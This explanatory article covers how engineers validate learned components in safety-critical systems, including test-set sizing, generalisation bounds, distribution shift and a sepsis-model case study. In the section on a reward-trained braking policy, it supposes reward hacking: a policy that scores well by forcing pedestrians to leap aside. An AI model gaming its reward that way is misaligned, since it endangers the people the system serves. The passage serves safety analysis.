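# Validating supervised, reinforcement and imitation learning in safety-critical systems

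## What does it mean to validate a learned component?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a radiation therapy machine or a car's brakes. Engineers now build parts of such systems with machine learning, which uses a program to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well, rather than having people write out rules by hand. Supervised learning fits a model to inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Imitation learning trains a model to act as demonstrators, usually human, have acted. A component can do well at any of these tasks and still be unsafe in use, and validation is the process of determining whether it is safe.

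The existing safety standard is high. According to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car reaching an occupied crossing without slowing. Its risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be. Since no system has zero risk, the National Academies committee defines a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to negotiate that level, and it changes over time, as the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would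 accept today.

Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. These are testable statements of what the system must or must not do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The vehicle as a whole must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The component that detects people in the camera images has more specific requirements. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on or close to the crossing. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, and it must locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

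The size of that share depends on the rest of the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) allows a conventional backup component to reduce what is required of the learned one. It also takes human oversight into account, but warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too much. The learned component's duty applies only within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work. For this car, those are British roads, in daylight, in variable weather. Outside them, the car must switch to manual driving or a fail-safe state.

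Verification checks that a component meets its written requirements, while validation checks that the component and the requirements themselves serve the intended safe purpose in real use. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues derive the figure of 50 metres from a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by roughly 20 km/h each second. A car braking evenly at that rate stops in three seconds and 25 metres, so either the figure includes another 25 metres for reaction time and error, or the derivation contains a mistake. A detector could pass every verification test at 50 metres in either case, and deciding whether 50 metres is the right distance is part of validation.

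Engineers gather all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist that a learned component can be called safe only in the context of the system around it, its role in that system and its surroundings. For example, failing to detect a pedestrian is less dangerous in a car that also monitors the road with radar.

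### Where learning breaks the chain

Conventional safety engineering follows the V-model. Engineers break the system's requirements into component requirements, and those into statements precise enough to code. They write the code, then test each level against its requirements, from the code up to the whole system. A reviewer can trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers and regulators, describes why trained models are hard to validate in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). Developers do not break the functional requirements down into statements that someone could code against. The requirements are only implicit in the training data, as pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so nobody can review them directly. In reinforcement learning, the reward function encodes the intended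 behaviour, along with any loopholes, and in imitation learning, recordings of the demonstrators encode it.

All these stand-ins are incomplete. Nobody can collect every possible input, so safety depends on the model behaving smoothly between the examples it has seen, as the National Academies committee observes. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public set of street videos, recorded in North America and Eastern Europe, against their own data requirements. They found no fog, no British pelican crossings, nobody running, nobody carrying an umbrella and no people with disabilities. In most images the pedestrians were very close to the car, although the requirement concerns people 50 metres away.

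A gap in the training data can also be harder to spot than a missing umbrella. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from a road-vehicle standard in which a detector ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. This gap resulted from what the cameras happened to record, not from an engineer's decision to exclude skateboarders.

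Rewards and demonstrations also have gaps. A reward function scores only the events its designer thought to include. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators encountered, and they also contain the demonstrators' mistakes.

Written requirements were never complete either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck": what a system must do is scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. The paper proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, to be tested with formal consistency checks, evidence and human review. That could well improve the requirements at the top of the V, but it would not fix the bottom, because even a perfect written requirement still has to reach the model through data, a reward or demonstrations.

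The National Academies committee compares a 5 per cent error rate, which counts as excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with software standards under which critical subsystems can have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is crude, because the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures of a whole subsystem, and a car films a pedestrian many times. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate would miss the same person in seven consecutive frames less than one time in a billion, and seven frames take under a quarter of a second. But misses are not independent, since a dark coat that blends into a hedge in one frame will probably blend into it in the next. Repetition therefore helps mainly with the easy cases, and the committee's conclusion that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap seems right.

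The committee would reorganize the V-model around scenarios. Engineers divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across an occupied crossing in the rain. For each situation and each learned component, they specify how much training data they need and along which dimensions the data must vary. They then train on growing amounts of data and plot the accuracy to estimate how much more data they would need to reach a target accuracy. They set tighter error limits for dangerous scenarios than for harmless ones.

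Each component must also report calibrated uncertainty (99 in 100 predictions made with 99 per cent confidence should be right) and raise an alarm when an input is unlike its training data. A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, includes a matrix that links data requirements to the safety requirements they support. One entry requires every image containing pedestrians to contain exactly one. That rule suits the system's narrow domain but would not suit places where several pedestrians often appear together, such as the street outside a school.

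The alarm is the weak point, because engineers can test it only on kinds of novelty they already know about. The committee concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent future novelties, and it judges that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Its procedure also suits perception better than control, because a catalogue of images can be fixed in advance, whereas a component that steers or brakes partly determines which inputs it receives next.

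### Three training objectives

In what follows, $x$ stands for whatever the component receives and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside it. Supervised learning minimises the average loss over labelled pairs:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its label, and $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output. The loss function $\ell$ converts the difference between output and label into a number that is larger for worse errors. Developers want the model to generalise, which means performing well on inputs it has never seen. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on the training data and expected error on new data from the same source. Statistical theory can bound this gap under assumptions that the committee notes do not hold in practice.

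Distribution shift is a separate problem, in which the situations encountered in use differ from those in the training data. It arises when the data cover the operational design domain unevenly, when simulated data differ from reality, or when cases that were rare in training become common in use.

Reinforcement learning needs more apparatus, because actions have consequences. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, written $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{U}, p, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible states of the world and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of actions. The function $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state $x_t$ and action $u_t$; "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. $R(x_t, u_t)$ is the reward for that step. A policy, $\pi_\theta$, is a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti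 and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode of $T$ steps. The sum in brackets is the return, the total discounted reward over the episode. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over trajectories the policy produces, which follow the distribution $p_{\pi_\theta}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision three seconds ahead has 74 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

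Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning, treats the demonstrator's actions as labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\, u_i\big)$$

There are $N$ recorded moments. In each, the demonstrator faced $x_i$ and did $u_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures disagreement, for instance the squared difference between two braking forces. (Another branch, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from the demonstrations and trains a policy on that. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the question of the right reward comes back.)

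Cloning uses the supervised learning formula with different symbols, but the formula doesn't show that the source of the inputs changes after training. The demonstrator's driving produces every $x_i$ during training, while the policy's own driving produces the inputs in use. There are therefore two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares a policy's outputs with recorded actions, without letting it act. A closed-loop test lets the policy act, so that its actions determine its next inputs.

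### One crossing, three components

Training a pedestrian detector lowers its average loss over all labelled images, but safety depends on whether it finds the particular person who is 50 metres away when the car must decide whether to brake. In a 2020 experiment by Gauerhof and colleagues, a detector built on a small network had an average miss rate of 29 per cent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. The rate was 8 per cent for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures are dated, but one would expect a similar gap whenever training minimises average loss over data in which most people stand close to the car.

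The problem remains even with a better score. For the similar task of detecting stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start from the requirement that a detector find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. They translate this and two related requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a single measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. Engineers must then show that a model scoring above 0.90 meets the original requirements, because a combined score can rise while misses become more frequent.

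Now suppose that engineers train a braking policy with a reward that subtracts 5 points for the delay of stopping and 1,000 for hitting someone. The policy with the highest expected return drives on whenever the chance of a collision is below one in 200. The ratio of the two penalties sets this threshold, even though nobody wrote down that such a risk was tolerable. Raising the collision penalty to a million would lower the threshold to one in 200,000, but the car might then stop for anybody loitering near the kerb and risk being hit from behind.

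This reward also doesn't penalize near misses. The policy loses nothing when a pedestrian jumps out of the way, so it could learn behaviour that forces pedestrians to jump. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on the intended goal. Even with a well-stated reward, the resulting policy would still need to be checked, because an average over trajectories can stay high when a disaster is rare enough. The policy would also have to learn in a simulator, because trial and error around real pedestrians is unacceptable, and simulated pedestrians step off the kerb only in the ways they were programmed to.

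Imitation learning avoids having to choose a numerical penalty for an injury. Engineers record people driving up to crossings and train the policy to reproduce their braking. But if the drivers were off the brake in 98 of every 100 recorded moments, a policy that never brakes agrees with them 98 per cent of the time. Drivers who rolled through while someone waited are also recorded as correct examples, and Gammelli and colleagues caution that imitation may perform poorly when the expert is suboptimal or inconsistent. A policy that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the crossing and moving faster than any driver in the recordings, has no example to follow there, and may err further. An open-loop test on those recordings would miss this, because they contain only the drivers' own approaches.

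| Component at the crossing | What training optimises | What safety needs | Where the two can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector (supervised) | Low average loss over labelled images | Finding each person in time to brake, throughout the operational design domain | Distant or unusual people weigh little in the average, or are missing from the data |
| Braking policy trained on reward | High expected return | Stopping for pedestrians without creating new hazards | The reward misprices or omits a harm; rare disasters barely move the average; the simulator differs from the street |
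| Braking policy copied from drivers | Low disagreement with recorded braking | Stopping even where drivers did not, and recovering from its own errors | Drivers' faults count as correct; the policy's own actions lead to situations no driver recorded |

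## What does a supervised model's accuracy prove?

A pedestrian detector can label every one of its training images correctly and still do no better than guessing on the street. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated how little training accuracy proves. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and gave every training image a random label, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". This left no relationship between the pictures and the labels to learn. They trained standard image-recognition networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

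One network trained on images with random labels got 100 per cent of those labels right. On new images it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing among ten categories would give. The same network, trained in the same way on the correct labels, also scored 100 per cent in training, but 85.75 per cent on new images. It was therefore impossible to tell from the training scores alone which version could classify new images.

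The network had about 1.65 million adjustable numbers and only 50,000 training images, which left plenty of room to memorise. Even on ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted every label, and its error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. A large network can also memorise human annotators' mistakes and still get a perfect training score.

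### The generalisation gap and three sets of data

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of a model $h$ on new data, $R(h)$, is then the probability that it gets a new input wrong. Its training error, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(h)$, is the fraction of training inputs it gets wrong. In these symbols, the generalisation gap is

$$G(h) = R(h) - \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(h)$$

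In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. Computing $R(h)$ exactly would require every input the component could ever receive, so developers estimate it from data not used in training.

Developers usually need two sets of data that the model was not trained on. They train many candidate models, with different sizes and settings, and compare them on the first set. Machine-learning engineers call this the validation set, although it has little to do with validating a system for safe use. The best-scoring model may have won partly by luck, so its score on this set, like its score on the training data, tends to overstate its accuracy. Developers leave the second set, the test set, unused until they have chosen a model.

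The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, proposed a further check, "independent data and learning verification", in their 2020 study *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The study turned the V-model into a W by adding this and other steps for managing data, training the model and moving it onto the aircraft's hardware. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that the check is meant to confirm that developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

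Such a check can catch problems that don't show up in any score. If developers cut videos into frames and split the frames at random between the training and test sets, nearly every test image will closely resemble a training image, and a network that has only memorised its training images will pass. Developers can avoid this by putting all the frames from a journey in the same set.

### What a held-out test supports

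Suppose the test set holds $n$ inputs, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs in use, and the developers fixed the model before looking at them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error is likely to stray from the true error:

$$\Pr\left(\left|R(h) - \hat{R}_{\text{test}}(h)\right| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Calling the right-hand side $\delta$, the accepted chance of a misleading sample, and solving for $n$ gives

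$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

This holds for any model and any distribution of inputs, and halving the tolerance takes four times as much data.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies it to a network that detects No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft so that the system can warn the pilots. The safety analysis allows a true miss rate of 12.4 per cent per image, and Pai requires a measured rate of at most 10 per cent. The tolerance is half of the difference, or 1.2 percentage points. To limit the chance of a misleading sample to 1 in 1,000, the test needs 26,393 independent images.

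The same formula can't size the training set in this form, although Pai suggests it can. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the data, and the training data determine the model. The random-label network is a counterexample. With 50,000 images and the same 1 in 1,000 chance, the formula would put the network's training error within 0.9 percentage points of its true error, but the actual difference was 90 points.

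Safety requirements often concern much rarer errors, and for those Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful. Pinning down an error rate to within 1 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 184 million images. A simpler argument needs far fewer, provided that the component makes no errors in the test at all. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent inputs without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

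$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Read the other way round, $n$ error-free samples bound the error rate at about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate below 1 in 10,000 the exact number is 29,956, or about 30,000.

The 95 per cent means that a component with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that a component that passes is good enough. Even a component ten times better than required would fail 26 per cent of the time. A test that allows one error needs about 47,000 samples, and the developers should decide in advance whether to allow it, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a bad component a second chance to pass.

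### Correlated images and reused tests

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but nobody should believe that a quarter of an hour of video establishes an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, and survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 clips of 300 frames each, and errors in two frames of the same clip have a correlation of 0.5. The 30,000 images then provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. An error-free test would support a claim that the error rate is at most 1.5 per cent, which is 150 times the limit if all the frames were independent. This correction requires an estimate of the correlation, but a test without errors provides no data for estimating it. The cautious choice is to count each clip as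 one sample, which raises the limit to 3 per cent.

Using one test set repeatedly also weakens the result. Suppose developers test 20 models on the same 30,000 images, and each model has a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on the test. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one model makes none is 64 per cent, and the developers would be tempted to install that model. Cima and colleagues accept that a team may evaluate several models on one test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees no longer hold.

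A standard control is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of models, which for 20 models doubles the requirement to about 60,000 images. That is a modest increase, but the method works only if the developers fix the list of models beforehand. If they study the failures, collect more images like them and retrain, each new model depends on the test set, which has in effect become training data. EASA warns in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) that correcting the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

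### What a single accuracy figure hides

Two hypothetical sign detectors each process 10,000 test images, 100 of which contain a sign. The first misses 90 signs and raises 10 false alarms, while the second misses 10 and raises 90, so both are 99 per cent accurate. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the first detector's errors do about eight times as much harm as the second's. Engineers who would rather not put a number on the harm of an accident can set separate limits for the two kinds of error. False alarms still need a limit, because pilots who hear many of them may stop paying attention. Pai's requirements cover only misses, and Pai concedes that this makes them too optimistic.

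An overall figure also hides how a model performs in rare conditions. Suppose a model makes no errors on 30,000 test images, 300 of which show fog. By the zero-failure rule, those 300 images support only the claim that the error rate in fog is at most about 1 per cent, which is 100 times weaker than the claim for the whole set. Supporting the stronger claim in fog would take 30,000 independent foggy images, again with no errors.

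*MLEAP* (2024), a research report written for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, lists among the common pitfalls of development reaching 95 per cent accuracy without asking how the errors in the other 5 per cent are spread. In one of the report's test cases, finding dents and lightning strikes on aircraft, the target was 95 per cent. A model could meet that target while missing 5 per cent of the damage at random or, if lightning strikes were rare in the data, while missing nearly all of them.

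Accuracy reveals nothing about whether a model's stated confidence deserves belief. The National Academies committee wants components to report calibrated uncertainty. A common measure sorts the test answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the fraction that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

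This is the expected calibration error, where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always reports 99.9 per cent confidence has an error of 4.9 percentage points. A car that combines the output of such a camera network with radar would give the camera too much weight. A low score can still hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in fog can cancel underconfidence in sunshine within a group. High confidence also takes a lot of data to check. To support a reported confidence of 99.99 per cent, engineers would need about 30,000 independent answers at that confidence, all of them right.

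All of these measures assume that the test labels are correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and paid human reviewers confirmed that 51 per cent of these were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten test sets and was at least 6 per cent for ImageNet. The errors could change which model looked best. With corrected ImageNet labels, a small network would overtake a larger one of the same design if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by only 6 per cent.

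If 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, a set of 30,000 test images would contain about 1,000 wrong labels. A perfect detector would appear to fail about 1,000 times, while one that had learned the annotators' habits might appear to do better. Testing for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires labels that are wrong considerably less often than that. Rechecking only the images where the model and the label disagree takes little work and removes false failures, but it misses the images where the annotator and the model both overlooked the same person.

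### From errors per image to a hazard rate

The tolerable rate for a hazard is usually set per flight or per hour, while a test measures errors per image. Pai works through the conversion for the taxiing aircraft. A missing or false warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, so aviation guidance allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of the failure's possible causes allows the learned component to miss a sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the component may miss 2 in 10,000 signs.

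The component does not rely on a single image. At its top taxiing speed of 30 knots the aircraft must detect a sign 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 of those metres and braking another 20, which leaves a little over a second for detection. In that window the network examines 12 images, and the component confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. If each image independently has a miss probability $p$, then

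$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

At $p = 0.124$ this equals the allowance of 2 in 10,000, which gives the limit of 12.4 per cent. At $p = 0.1$ it is about 1 in 20,000, so a network that fails on a tenth of all images can still be part of a component that very rarely misses a sign.

That result depends mostly on the assumption that misses are independent. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same condition, weather and light, so whatever causes a miss in one image may cause misses in the others. Suppose that one sign in 100 is so faded that the network never detects it, and that it misses the other signs in 9.1 per cent of images. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the component now misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the allowance. If misses were perfectly correlated, so that the network detected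 each sign either in all 12 images or in none, it would miss one sign in ten.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. That distinction is sound, but Pai also claims that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", and the faded sign shows that a network can meet the per-image requirement and still fail the requirement for whole signs. The requirement that matters is the rate of missed signs. Verifying it directly takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, even if engineers record 12 images on each approach.

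The conversion also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, and that the mix of weather, light and airports stays the same for as long as anyone relies on the figure. If the aircraft starts flying to foggy airports more often, $p$ will rise even though the network hasn't changed.

For a component that guards against accidents on its own, the allowance is far smaller. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their design has three subsystems, each with two channels. All three must agree before the train accepts a result, and otherwise it falls back to a safe state. They calculate a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours, which they judge good enough for certification, even if all the sensors are cameras.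 They limit this to speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

This result also depends on independence, in this case between channels. Suppose each of three subsystems wrongly reports a clear track in 1 of 100 encounters with an obstacle. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in a million encounters. If only 1 per cent of each subsystem's errors come from a shared cause, such as fog or a gap in common training data, all three are wrong about once in 10,000. Three cameras looking down the same track in the same fog are unlikely to fail independently. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding sensors based on other technologies, which would help, although radar and camera networks can still be built on the same wrong definition of an obstacle.

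### What theory can promise

A generalisation bound guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, the gap between training error and true error is smaller than $\epsilon$. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. If the bound were tight, developers could rely on the training score and would need less test data. But the guarantee covers average error on inputs from the same source as the training data, so even a perfect bound would not show how the model performs in rare conditions or in a new city.

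The classical bound uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible assignment of two labels. A family with a small VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary labels, so when one of its models does fit the real ones, it has probably found a real pattern. EASA gives the bound as

$$G(h) < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

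where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of training examples.

For large networks, $d$ is enormous. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with $2n + k$ adjustable parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs that consist of $k$ numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the network in their experiment has. If $d$ is 1.65 million, roughly that network's number of adjustable parameters, a bound of one percentage point would require about 200 billion labelled images. Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a family of models fits random labels on a given data set, also gives a trivial bound, because these networks fit random labels almost perfectly and the measure is therefore close to its maximum.

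These bounds are correct but useless here, because they apply equally to the network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two forms of regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. This suggests that regularisation is not the main reason large networks generalise. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that training on real data picks out a model that generalises, even though the family of models is not simple.

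PAC-Bayes bounds get closer, because they depend on what training did with the data. The developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over networks before seeing the data and ends up with another, $Q$, after training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

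The term $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training moved the distribution. Memorising random labels moves it further than learning a simple pattern does. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, used a refined version of this bound for networks with many more parameters than training examples. On a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task, one network's test error was 3.4 per cent and the guaranteed upper limit was 16.1 per cent. That was a real advance on bounds above 100 per cent, but a test is still far more precise. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The PAC-Bayes guarantee is also for a network that draws new parameters for each input, which an engineer would not install in an aircraft.

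The aviation studies came to similar conclusions. Based on the first CoDANN report, EASA finds that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points developers to bounds obtained from testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data.

The MLEAP researchers tried several bounds on real aviation tasks, including air traffic control transcription, aircraft damage inspection, and drone collision avoidance, where a small network replaces the system's lookup tables. The bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to add confidence that behaviour seen in testing would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation,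 so a developer who used one to choose between networks could pick the worse one. They recommend supplementing bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate instead of a single answer.

Arthur Clavière of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace describes a method that may improve on statistical bounds for small networks. It repeatedly divides the space of possible inputs and uses formal verification, which is mathematical proof by computer, to bound the generalisation error. The bound is proven, so it has no confidence level attached. The method suits networks that approximate a function of a few well-defined, bounded inputs, and the collision-avoidance network seems a natural candidate. Camera images have too many inputs for this approach. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and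 halving the range of each just once would produce $2^{3072}$ regions to check.

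## Why do accurate supervised models fail in use?

A held-out test covers only inputs from the same source as the test set, and that source can change once the component is in a car or a hospital. Even a large test set of independent, correctly labelled images may not represent the conditions the component now encounters.

### Three causes of distribution shift

The simplest cause of distribution shift is training data that does not cover the whole operational design domain. For example, the National Academies committee notes that a network trained on clear photographs of stop signs will struggle with signs photographed in harsh conditions.

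Another cause is training on simulated data. Developers simulate situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record, such as a child running in front of a fast car, but every simulator leaves something out. If simulated fog has the same density everywhere, a network can do well in simulation and fail in a real fog bank. AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method, requires developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and demonstrate that none of them matters for safety, but they can only do this for gaps someone has noticed.

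The remaining cause is a change in the mix of common and rare cases. Training achieves a low average error partly by accepting more errors on rare cases. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the inputs and the model's error rate in that group is $e_g$, the overall error is

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 20 per cent in heavy rain, and that 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the test set appear in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent. In a wetter city, where 30 per cent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, it is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 6.7 per cent. The overall miss rate has more than tripled, although the rate in each kind of weather is unchanged.

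The mix of weather also affects which model is best. A rival detector that misses 3 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 5 per cent in heavy rain would lose on the original test, where it would miss 3.1 per cent overall. In the wetter city it would miss 3.6 per cent, about half as many as the detector that won the test. The rival is better wherever more than about 12 per cent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain.

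Developers who know a model's error in each group can recalculate its overall error for any new mix of groups. Estimating the error is harder when nobody has thought of the relevant groups or when the labels are misleading. Some of the best-documented cases of these problems come from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with patients' records.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

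Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

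The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. It therefore caught 33 per cent of the cases, compared with the 18 per cent expected from picking the same number of patients at random.

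Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had taken its sepsis labels from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

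Singh said that Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but did not say that its analysis was wrong. This was a failure of validation in the strict sense, because the model met a requirement that didn't serve its purpose. Testing it on more patients with the same labels would only have confirmed Epic's figure more precisely.

The Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, where warnings are most needed.

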